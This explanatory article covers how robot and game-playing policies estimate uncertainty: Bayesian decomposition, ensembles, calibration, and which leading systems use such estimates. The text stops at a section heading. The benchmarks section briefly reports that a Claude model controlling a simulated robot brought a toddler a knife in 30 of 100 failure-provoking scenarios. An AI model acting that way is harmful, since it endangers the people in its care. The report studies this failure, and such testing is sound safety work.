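# Why uncertainty estimates are rarely built into leading imitation and reinforcement learning systems

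## What does it mean for a policy to know what it does not know?

A policy is a learned function that chooses an action from what a system observes. Policies steer robot arms, play games and drive cars, and most eventually meet a situation unlike anything in their training data. Uncertainty estimation, a branch of machine learning, tries to detect these situations by giving each decision a number that should be high when the decision is likely to be wrong and low otherwise. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes the goal with a popular phrase, systems that "know what they don't know". This is a figure of speech for a relation that can be measured, between the number given to a policy's decisions and how often those decisions fail.

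Methods for producing such numbers have existed for decades. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to work by MacKay in 1992 and Neal in 1995. Yet most policies don't use these methods. *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lockwood and Si, 2022) found that many standard algorithms made little or no attempt to quantify uncertainty, and linked this to failures in new situations.

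### A robot arm and a wine glass

Engineers have two main ways to train a policy for a robot arm that moves mugs from a kitchen counter to a rack.

Imitation learning trains a policy to act as demonstrators did. People guide a robot arm through a task a few hundred times while a computer records the camera images and the commands. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, a neural network learns to predict the recorded command y from the observation x. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For policies that output probabilities, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the training objective as minimising the average of −log p(y|x) over the demonstrations. This quantity is small when the network assigns high probability to the commands the demonstrators gave.

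Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write the objective as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The arm might earn 1 when a mug lands on the rack and 0 at every other step. Because most steps then bring no reward, many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state or an action. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the arm reliably racks the mug ten steps later has a value of about 0.90, though its immediate reward is 0.

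Suppose someone leaves a wine glass on the counter, and none of the policy's demonstrations or trials involved one. The policy still produces an action, because this kind of network turns any image into probabilities that sum to one. Rudner and Toner give the example of a zip-code reader, which has to spread its probability over the ten digits even when the picture shows a squashed bug. They argue that adding a "none of the above" output would not help much, because developers have no data that represent everything it would need to cover.

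A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The arm can cause one even without a new object. An early slip may take it to a position that the demonstrators rarely visited. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that another error is more likely there.

### Ignorance and randomness

Suppose the policy gives 50% to one grasp and 50% to another. Two very different situations can lie behind that output.

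With an ordinary mug, half of the demonstrators may have grasped the handle and half the rim. Both grasps work, and a thousand more demonstrations would not change the split. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data and more data would not reduce it. With the wine glass, the even split comes from a lack of evidence, and a few dozen demonstrations with glasses would probably remove it. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more of the right data would reduce it.

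*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026) gives the example of a submersible looking for treasure, which can turn left into a strong current or turn right. It has gone left 100 times and reached the treasure 90 times. It has gone right once, successfully. Nobody can predict the outcome of the next left turn, but its odds are well known. The odds for the right turn are almost unknown, because the submersible has tried it only once.

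In reinforcement learning, randomness can enter through the rewards, the observations or the actions. Lockwood and Si contrast chess, which has no aleatoric uncertainty, with poker, which has a lot. They also give the example of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which fog hides the opponent's units and no amount of training lets a player see through it.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the set-up, however. If right-handed demonstrators always took the handle and left-handed ones the rim, a second camera that showed the demonstrator's hands would make a seemingly random choice predictable. Lockwood and Si note more generally that adding an input feature can "reduce" supposedly irreducible uncertainty, although it also changes the problem. Gillis and Trappenberg call the division a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on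 the chosen inputs and model class.

### Putting numbers on the two parts

The usual way to separate them comes from Bayesian statistics. Before training, a prior distribution assigns a plausibility to every possible setting w of the network's weights. Updating the prior on the training data D gives the posterior, p(w|D), the probability distribution over models that remains. Settings that fit the demonstrations keep their probability and others lose it. For a new observation x, the Bayesian prediction averages over everything that is left:

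p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

The method weights each model's prediction by its posterior probability. The demonstrations force the models to make similar predictions about mugs, but their predictions about the wine glass may still differ. The method treats this difference as epistemic uncertainty.

Shannon entropy supplies the unit. For a set of probabilities p it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which comes to 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for an even choice between two. The decomposition is then

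epistemic part = H[p(y|x,D)] − average over models of H[p(y|x,w)]

H[p(y|x,D)] is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The formula subtracts the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which counts as the aleatoric part. The remainder, the epistemic part, is the mutual information between the action and the weights, or the number of bits one would expect to learn about the weights by finding out the right action. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived this split in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have a posterior distribution instead of single values. It remains in common use, for instance in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026).

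Two equally probable models, A and B, and two actions, handle and rim, are enough to show how it works.

| Probabilities for handle/rim | Averaged prediction | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50/50, B 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A 90/10, B 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| A 100/0, B 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A 100/0, B 100/0 | 100/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

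When both models give 50/50, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the epistemic part is 0, because the models agree. When each is certain of a different action, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, so the formula needs the separate models' predictions to tell them apart, and a single network's probabilities are not enough. In the bottom row, both models are certain of the same wrong grasp, so every uncertainty value is 0 and the calculation does not detect the error. Rudner and Toner warn that no one can rule this out for a given input.

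Robot commands are often continuous, such as a position in centimetres, and variance can then replace entropy. Suppose model A predicts a grip 2 cm from the object's edge and model B predicts one 6 cm from it, each with a variance of 1 cm². The two means each differ from their average of 4 cm by 2 cm, so the epistemic part is 4 cm², the aleatoric part is 1 cm² and the total is 5 cm². Variance can fail to reflect disagreement between models, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) describes. If model A predicts a grip at either the left or the right edge, with equal probability, and model B predicts one in the middle, their means are the same, so the epistemic variance is zero even though the models predict different actions. Mutual information is above zero in this case because it depends on the whole shape of each predicted distribution.

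Critics of the entropy formula cite, among other examples, the case of two models that are each certain but contradict each other. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that current definitions of epistemic uncertainty give contradictory answers here. Uncertainty is as high as it can be if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible, since only two remain out of infinitely many. They derive the second result from axioms by Wimmer and colleagues (2022), who question whether entropy and mutual information are the right measures at all in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Others define epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data, in which case it depends on how many similar objects the demonstrations contained. For a robot arm about to close its gripper, disagreement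 seems the more useful definition, because two remaining models that recommend opposite actions leave it no better off than two hundred would.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection. People usually want the epistemic part to measure how much uncertainty would fall with unlimited further data. The formula only estimates that drop from the models available now, and the estimate can be far off. The two parts also often rise and fall together in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the supposedly separate aleatoric and epistemic scores had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. It seems safest to take the epistemic part literally, as a measure of disagreement among whichever models somebody has trained.

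### Four ways to approximate the posterior

A useful network has far too many weights for anyone to compute its posterior exactly, so practical methods work with a stand-in.

An ensemble is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, which lead them to different solutions. The averaged prediction is the mean of their outputs, and the entropy formula applies with the networks as its models. Five is a common number, according to Gillis and Trappenberg. Training on the mug demonstrations pushes all five towards similar outputs for mugs, but nothing in training makes them agree on a wine glass. Ensembles have no explicit prior, so their link to Bayesian inference is looser than that of other methods, though some researchers interpret an ensemble as an average over several separate regions of high posterior probability. Lockwood and Si describe a version for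 reinforcement learning that needs less computation, the bootstrapped deep Q-network, in which ten output heads share one body and the variance across the heads is used to approximate the posterior variance.

Dropout, which sets a random fraction of a network's units to zero at each training step, was introduced to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for an agent that predicts future reward. The program runs the same observation through the network K times, each time with a new random set of units zeroed. Each pass returns a mean and a spread for the predicted reward. The average of the spreads estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means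 estimates epistemic uncertainty. This method needs one trained network instead of many, but it requires K passes per decision.

A Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty in a trained network's weights by measuring how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the loss rises slowly as a weight changes, many other values would have fitted the data nearly as well, so that weight is uncertain. The method approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, whose covariance is the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives (here the loss is the negative logarithm of the posterior). For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so most practical versions treat only the network's last layer.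 They need no retraining, so they can be added to a finished policy.

Weight sampling draws whole networks from the posterior or an approximation of it. Markov chain Monte Carlo does this with a random walk through the space of weights that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. One variant, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds a specific amount of noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights keep moving instead of converging. The program saves the weights at intervals and averages the saved networks' predictions. Variational inference instead fits a simple distribution to the posterior, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and samples from that. Each weight then needs a mean and a width, which doubles the number of learnable parameters.

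### Calibrated about what?

The resulting probabilities may not be trustworthy. They are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. Rudner and Toner give the example of a program that looks for disease in eye scans. If the program is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it assigns an 80% probability of disease should show disease. A single scan can't show whether the program is calibrated, because calibration is a property of many predictions together.

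Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds. Someone who knows only that the arm succeeds with 70% of all objects, and so forecasts 70% every time, is perfectly calibrated but gives a mug and a wine glass the same chance of success. Calibration can also fail when the setting changes. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that rescaling a network's confidence on held-out data improves calibration on familiar inputs but does not help identify unfamiliar ones.

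For a policy there is a further complication, because its probabilities can concern at least three different things.

Behaviour cloning produces probabilities for the next action. They are calibrated if, for example, demonstrators grasp the handle in 80% of the cases where the policy assigns that action a probability of 80%. This calibration measures how well the policy predicts what demonstrators do, not how well it predicts whether the grasp will hold.

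A value function predicts an amount of reward, so calibration means that intervals meant to contain the eventual total 80% of the time do so. Zanger shows that uncertainty about this total can differ widely from uncertainty about a single step. In another version of the submersible's task, a logbook holds 151 dives, of which 50 began with a left turn and 101 with a right turn. The left turn leads to waters that earlier dives have covered, while the right turn leads to large unexplored regions. A count of first moves would make the left turn seem less familiar, even though most of the uncertainty about what can follow lies to the right.

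The owner of the kitchen cares whether the whole task succeeds, which can be nearly certain even when two next actions are equally likely, as with the mug and its two good grasps. Conversely, the arm's first move towards a wine glass may be obvious while the outcome is very doubtful. Small risks also compound, so a task with 50 steps succeeds only about 60% of the time if each step independently has a 99% chance of going right. *Physical AI* cites robomimic, a comparison of six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks. In that comparison, low error in predicting held-out demonstrations did not guarantee that the robot completed the task, so accurate next-action prediction is poor evidence of task success.

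### Why people want the estimates

Exploration is the oldest use of epistemic uncertainty in reinforcement learning. An agent that learns by trial and error gains most from exploring where its epistemic uncertainty is high, and little where the uncertainty is only noise. Zanger gives the example of a submersible that descends 25 rows of a grid and finds treasure only if it turns right every time. Random turns succeed with probability 2⁻²⁵, or about once in thirty million dives. A submersible that keeps track of untried actions and steers towards them needs a few hundred dives at most, since there are only 325 positions with two actions each. In problems too large for such a record, ensembles and dropout can be used instead. Charpentier and colleagues apply Thompson sampling to both methods. The agent picks one of its models at random and takes the action with the highest predicted value under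 that model, so its behaviour varies most where the models disagree.

A cautious policy uses the same number with the opposite sign, so uncertainty counts against an action. In Zanger's example, the sea is now full of krakens and the submersible has the logbooks of earlier divers. The sensible plan is to combine stretches of route that the logs cover and treat every undocumented action as dangerous. A robot that learns only from recordings, or one that works near people, is in a similar position. Depeweg and colleagues separated the two kinds of uncertainty in the objective, so an expert can set separately how strongly a policy should avoid random outcomes and situations where its model may be wrong.

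A policy can also stop the arm when its uncertainty estimate crosses a threshold and call a person to deal with the wine glass. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, an imitation method in which the robot requests help when the members of an ensemble of policies disagree, which marks a state as novel, or when the estimated probability of completing the task is low, which marks it as risky. The thresholds determine how often the person has to step in, and engineers can choose such thresholds from held-out examples, for instance by conformal prediction. The method depends on the accuracy of both estimates. If the ensemble agrees on a bad grasp and the predicted chance of success is high, the robot doesn't request help.

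The fourth use is deciding which data to collect next, and experiments directly support using the decomposition for this. Depeweg and colleagues trained a network on 750 points from a curve with varying noise, sampling some regions densely and others sparsely. The epistemic part was highest where data were scarce, whereas total uncertainty failed to pick out those regions. They then used the model's uncertainty to select additional data over 150 rounds, on three toy problems. Selecting by the epistemic part gave better predictions than selecting by the total on the noisy curve (an average test log-likelihood of −1.79 against −1.92, where higher is better) and on a simulated control problem (1.18 against 0.57). On the third problem, where the two measures behave alike, the results were about equal. Bickford Smith and colleagues object to the formula but accept that it is useful for this purpose.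 They argue that it approximates how much the next observation will reduce uncertainty about the model's weights, which is a reasonable guide to data collection, though not the best one when the aim is better predictions.

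## Do the strongest systems use uncertainty estimates?

Most of the strongest systems do not use uncertainty estimates, judging by the methods developers had published by late 2026. Some strong agents for games and control estimate epistemic uncertainty, usually to guide exploration. Published descriptions of the leading robot policies and language-model training recipes generally include no such estimate. But companies often publish only part of a method, so an omission from a product announcement is weaker evidence that a system lacks an estimate than an omission from a full technical report.

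### Games, control and world models

AlphaZero (2018), which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, trains a network to suggest moves and predict the result, then searches ahead from the current position. The search gives each move a bonus proportional to P√N/(1+n), where P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of simulations run from the position and n is the number that tried this move. With P = 0.2 and N = 100, the formula gives 2 for an untried move and 0.2 for one tried nine times. The bonus favours moves the search has rarely tried, but n only counts simulations and doesn't show whether the network met similar positions in training.

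KataGo, an open-source Go program, comes closer. Its network also predicts the error in its own evaluations, and the search gives less weight to evaluations with a high predicted error. The network learns to predict this error from games KataGo plays against itself, so the predicted error isn't guaranteed to be high in positions those games never reach.

Most other well-known agents use simpler methods. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned by proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Soft actor-critic (2018), a standard algorithm for continuous control, trains a policy alongside two critics, networks that estimate the value of its actions. Lockwood and Si note that researchers who add uncertainty estimates to such algorithms generally add them to the critic. The main exception among game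 agents is Agent57 (2020), which receives extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

World-model agents learn to predict the results of their actions, then train a policy on simulated experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which used one set of training settings across more than 150 tasks and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. Its world model can generate several different futures from the same state, but they all come from one trained model, and the method includes no ensemble to show where that model lacks data. DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned to collect diamonds from recordings alone and, as a precaution, keeps its policy close to the recorded behaviour.

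### Robots and language models

Generalist robot policies are large pretrained models that turn images and instructions into robot actions for many tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) states that these policies have no built-in measure of uncertainty, and proposes adding one based on disagreement within a small ensemble.

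*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes no estimate of epistemic uncertainty in its main text. It presents a policy with about 5 billion parameters that produces actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into a sequence of 50 movements in five small steps. Different noise can lead to different movements, so the policy can reproduce more than one way of grasping a mug. Its success rates often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data and fall to between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues add that the dataset is so large that it is hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen.

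An earlier model from the same company learns from its own attempts. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) has a robot try a task, records whether it succeeded and has people take over to correct mistakes. A value function then scores the recorded actions, and the policy trains on all of them, with a label marking those that did better than expected. This more than doubled the number of successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. People use their own judgement, instead of an uncertainty estimate, to decide when to intervene. Physical Intelligence has since opened newer models to outside developers, but its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) mainly covers how customers can fine-tune and run them.

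Google DeepMind splits robot control between an action model and a reasoning model, as it did in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) mentions no uncertainty estimate in the action model. The reasoning model plans the task and directs the action model, and a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the reasoning model requests human intervention when uncertain. The announcement does not explain how the model decides to make such a request. A newer version followed in November, and the summary of *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) lists better dexterity, reliability and safety without naming a mechanism.

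General-purpose language models can now control robots too. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) cites tests in which OpenAI's Astra beat state-of-the-art robot policies at manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details of how they train such models, so the best-documented training methods come from developers of open-weight models.

One of these is group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025). The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct and receive 1 each, while the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer scores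 about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The standard deviation measures how much the rewards for one model's answers vary, so it is zero if the model gives the same wrong answer eight times. Some researchers have added ensembles of reward models, the networks that supply the reward when no exact check exists, but DeepSeek-R1's training method does not include one.

The table lists what the published methods contain. Its last column shows quantities that readers could mistake for epistemic uncertainty.

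| System | Epistemic uncertainty in the published method | Similar-looking quantity |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None described | Visit counts in the search |
| KataGo | Learned error estimate, which affects the search | – |
| Soft actor-critic | Only the gap between two critics, which affects training | Policy entropy |
| Agent57 | Novelty bonus, which affects exploration and training | – |
| DreamerV3 | None described | Return distribution, policy entropy |
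| π∗0.6 | None described; people decide when to intervene | Return distribution |
| π0.7 | None described in the main text | Quality and mistake labels |
| Gemini Robotics 2, action model | None mentioned in the announcement | – |
| Gemini Robotics 2, reasoning model | Requests for help when uncertain, by an unpublished mechanism | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None described | Spread of rewards, limit on drift |

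### Quantities that resemble uncertainty estimates

A distributional value function predicts a probability for each possible total reward instead of a single average. Amin and colleagues use 201 bins on a scale from −1 to 0, where 0 means the task is complete and lower values mean more steps remain. If half of all attempts to rack a mug from a certain position score −0.2 and the other half −1, the correct prediction has two equal peaks however many attempts the robot makes, so the width of the distribution reflects aleatoric uncertainty. For a position the robot has never reached, the network still produces a distribution, which may be narrow. Lockwood and Si call such distributions a poor estimate of uncertainty.

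The robot's training does not use the width of the distribution. It multiplies each bin's value by its probability and adds the results. In this example the total is −0.6, the same as for a position from which every attempt scores −0.6. The bins also help because they turn predicting a number into a classification problem. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother et al., 2024) found that value functions trained this way performed better and scaled better to large networks.

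Paired critics correct a tendency to overestimate value. Suppose the arm has two grasps, each truly worth 0.5, and a critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The higher of the two estimates is 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.55. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates therefore inflates the value, even when each estimate is right on average. The error can grow when these inflated values become targets for further training. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) counters this by training two critics and using the lower estimate in the target. Soft actor-critic adopted the same method.

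The lower of the two critics' estimates equals their average minus half the gap between them, so disagreement acts as a small penalty. But both critics learn from the same data and towards the same targets, so their estimates for an unfamiliar action can easily agree and still be wrong. The finished policy also doesn't use either critic when it chooses actions. SAC-N, a method for learning from fixed data, replaces the pair with a large ensemble, which makes the uncertainty penalty much stronger.

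Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. Soft actor-critic adds weighted entropy to the reward so that the policy keeps trying different actions instead of settling early on one. In the common version, the algorithm adjusts the weight during training until the average entropy reaches a target chosen by the engineer. The average entropy therefore depends on that target and need not fall as the policy learns more. High entropy can also mean that several actions work, as with the mug's two good grasps.

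Many recipes also limit how far a policy can drift from a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. Amin and colleagues give the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times a measure of the distance between the two policies. When that measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common way to compare probability distributions, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the reference policy's average. If the reference policy splits evenly between two grasps and one has an advantage 0.1 higher, β = 0.1 moves the split to about 73/27, while β = 0.01 makes the better grasp almost certain. The limit protects the policy against errors in the value function, but β is usually the same everywhere, regardless of how much data supports the estimate of A. In the wine glass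 example, the new policy and the reference policy may have identical action probabilities and both favor a bad grasp, in which case the distance between them is zero.

The labels in π0.7 look even more like a confidence score, but they are inputs used to request a good performance. People rated the quality of the training data from 1 to 5 and marked whether the robot made a mistake, and the policy learned how actions differ between good and bad attempts. In use, Ai and colleagues always set quality to 5 and mistake to false, so the values are the same for the mug and the wine glass. The labels clearly help training, though. In a test on laundry folding, adding lower-quality demonstrations could make a policy without the labels worse, while a policy with them kept improving.

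### Strong methods that did use explicit estimates

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials* (Chua et al., 2018) introduced PETS, which trains an ensemble of five networks to predict how a robot's state will change after each action. Each network also predicts how random that change is. To choose an action, a planner proposes many action sequences and simulates each one repeatedly with different members of the ensemble. It picks the sequence with the highest average reward and executes only the first action before planning again. If a sequence earns a reward of 1 according to one network and 0 according to the other four, its average is 0.2, so the planner is unlikely to choose a sequence because of one network's mistake.

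On a simulated running robot, PETS matched soft actor-critic with an eighth of the data and proximal policy optimisation with 1/125 of it. Later methods kept the ensemble for tasks with compact inputs such as joint angles, and researchers working with fixed datasets used disagreement among its models as a penalty. The best-known agents that learn from images do without an ensemble. DreamerV3, for example, trains one larger world model and a policy that chooses actions directly, which avoids running thousands of simulations before each action.

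Novelty bonuses had similar success in games. When almost every screen is new, a record of what the agent has already tried, like the submersible's, does little to help it find unfamiliar states. Lockwood and Si describe a substitute called random network distillation. One network has random weights that never change, and a second learns to predict the first network's output on the states the agent visits. The second network's error is usually small for familiar states and large for new ones, so the agent can receive it as a reward.

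Never Give Up, by Badia and colleagues (2020), multiplied this long-term signal by a bonus for states unlike those seen earlier in the same episode. It judged similarity using features trained to identify which action the agent had taken between two consecutive screens. These features tend to leave out changes that the agent cannot influence, so random flicker on the screen earns little reward. Agent57 added a controller that learned how much to explore in each game, and became the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, including several in which an agent may act for a long time before it earns any points.

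Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames. Kapturowski and colleagues kept the novelty bonus in *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (2022) and reached the same result with 390 million. The bonus was therefore useful in games where rewards are hard to find, and it remained in use there. Robot policies and language models need it less, probably because demonstrations or pretraining already take them to states where some attempts succeed. DreamerV3 found diamonds without a novelty bonus, though it received a reward for each of 12 milestones along the way.

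### Uncertainty without an estimate

A policy may also act sensibly under uncertainty without computing a separate number for it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega et al., 2019) sets out the theory for networks with memory that train on many related tasks without an input that identifies the current task.

A simple example is a network that predicts coin flips. Before each training sequence, a program picks one of two coins at random. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the first flip is heads. Of every 100 training sequences that start this way, about 90 come from the first coin and 10 from the second. The next flip is heads in 81 of those 90 and 1 of those 10, or 82 in total. A network that minimises its average prediction error must learn to predict heads with 82% probability. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, although nobody gave the network a prior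 or a formula. The network can compute this probability by keeping track of the difference between the number of heads and tails so far.

The same reasoning applies to actions. Suppose a robot arm trains in simulation with mugs that may be full or empty, and gets no reward if it spills. The best policy may be to lift the mug slightly, feel its weight and then choose a speed. Training a policy to maximise average reward over all the mugs will teach it this test if the test is worth the time. The policy then acts as if it had an estimate of how full the mug is and were gathering information to improve that estimate.

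In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on prediction tasks and on bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of reward. The problems were simple enough for the exact Bayesian solution to be available. The trained networks behaved almost identically to that solution, and their internal states matched it closely enough that each system could approximately simulate the other.

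OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) also provides evidence from a real robot. The researchers trained a policy with memory in simulations with widely varying physics, such as different cube sizes and amounts of friction. When they erased the memory during a test, the policy slowed down and then recovered, as one would expect if it had been storing what it learned about its surroundings.

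The prior in all of these cases is the set of training tasks, which limits what the policy can be uncertain about. The arm that tests the weight of mugs, for example, can represent uncertainty about how full they are, but not about whether a wine glass will break. Similarly, if the coin network is given a fair coin, it still treats each flip as evidence for one of its two biased coins. Once heads is ahead by two, the odds for the first coin are 81 to 1 and the network predicts heads with 89% probability, when the true figure is 50%. An exact Bayesian calculation with the same prior would make the same mistake. Real networks can do worse, because training doesn't constrain how they behave after a history that never occurred in it.

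This approach also does not give a supervisor an explicit uncertainty estimate. The belief is spread through the network's memory, so a person who wants to stop the arm when uncertainty passes a threshold would need a separate method to extract it. The visual memory in π0.7 holds up to six past frames, taken one second apart. It may help the policy detect that a grasp has just slipped, but the published results do not test whether the policy acts like a Bayesian learner.

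### What benchmarks reward

Most benchmarks score a policy by its average reward or success rate, so a policy gets no credit for declining a task it would have failed. Suppose one policy attempts 100 tasks, completes 80 and breaks something in the other 20. A second policy is identical except that it declines 25 of the tasks, 18 that it would have failed and 7 that it would have completed. It completes 73 tasks and breaks something in only 2, but the first policy ranks higher on success rate, 80% to 73%. If each breakage cancels the benefit of c successes, the second policy is better whenever c is above 7/18, or about 0.39, and most people would put c far higher for a robot in their own kitchen.

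Published robot results fit this pattern. Ai and colleagues report success rates, progress through a task and successes per hour, and a robot that waits for a person has fewer successes per hour. Average scores can also hide serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to exploit KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings, although they were weak players by normal standards. KataGo's results in ordinary play had given little sign of the problem.

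Developers have begun to score other behaviour. The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark gives credit for asking for help and, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, also covers judging whether a task is physically feasible. But it tests the reasoning model, which may not notice that the action model is about to fail. Skill at asking for help in a text conversation also may not carry over to a robot. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues moved Claude models from written scenarios to a simulated robot, the models often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home.

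Incentives explain the lack of refusals better than they explain the lack of uncertainty estimates in general. An estimate that improved exploration or the choice of training data would raise average scores, as the novelty bonus did for Agent57, so developers would have good reason to adopt it. Römer and colleagues report such a gain from using ensemble disagreement to choose robot demonstrations. Leading systems still do without these estimates, which suggests that developers find them too computationally demanding, too unreliable or less useful than putting the same effort into more data and larger models.

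## Why is Bayesian inference so hard to scale to large networks?

A Bayesian treatment needs a probability for every possible setting of a network's weights, and a large network has far more settings than anyone can evaluate. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

For any one setting w, the top of the fraction is easy to compute. A program runs the network on the training data D, finds the probability it assigns to the correct answers and multiplies that by the prior. The bottom, p(D), is the integral of the top over all settings. Even a crude approximation that tries ten values for each weight needs 100 evaluations for two weights and ten billion for ten weights. For 25 million weights, it needs 1 followed by 25 million zeros. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, describes Bayesian inference as scoring hypotheses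 by how well they agree with the data, and argues that modern networks contain too many hypotheses to score. Ordinary training avoids the integral because p(D) is the same for every setting, so it doesn't affect which setting is best.

### The cost of an approximation

Approximations remove the integral but can still require too much memory and computation. For a policy with 7 billion weights, the full covariance matrix in a Laplace approximation would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, one for every pair of weights, and take up about 98 billion gigabytes at two bytes each. The computation can also grow with the cube of the number of weights, so doubling the network can multiply the work by eight. Antorán Cabiscol avoided the matrix by drawing posterior samples with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks. This worked for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 1.2 million images,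 apparently the first time anyone had done so at that scale without treating some of the weights as independent. But ResNet-50 has 25 million weights, 1/280 as many as the 7-billion-weight policy.

An ensemble needs no covariance matrix, but its demands grow in proportion to its size. As *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains, each member needs its own copy of the weights and its own pass through the network for every input. Suppose a policy has 7 billion parameters and stores each in 16 bits, or two bytes:

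- one copy: 7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB
- five copies: 5 × 14 GB = 70 GB

A graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory could hold all five networks, with 10 GB left for intermediate results. A 24 GB card has room for only one. Training needs much more memory, since a common recipe takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. That comes to 112 GB for one network and 560 GB for five at once. Engineers can train the five one after another instead, but that takes five times as long as training one.

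Running several copies of a network also slows decisions. If one pass takes a tenth of a second, a single policy can make ten decisions a second, but five copies running in turn can make only two. Five GPUs restore the speed at five times the hardware cost. Using fewer copies would help, but "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" (2017), which introduced deep ensembles, tested sizes from 5 to 15 and found a clear benefit at five and little further improvement beyond ten.

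Sharing layers among the ensemble members, as in the bootstrapped deep Q-network, saves most of the memory and time, but the members can then differ only in the layers they don't share. If the shared layers represent the wine glass as a mug, every member uses the same wrong representation.

### Is the exact posterior any good?

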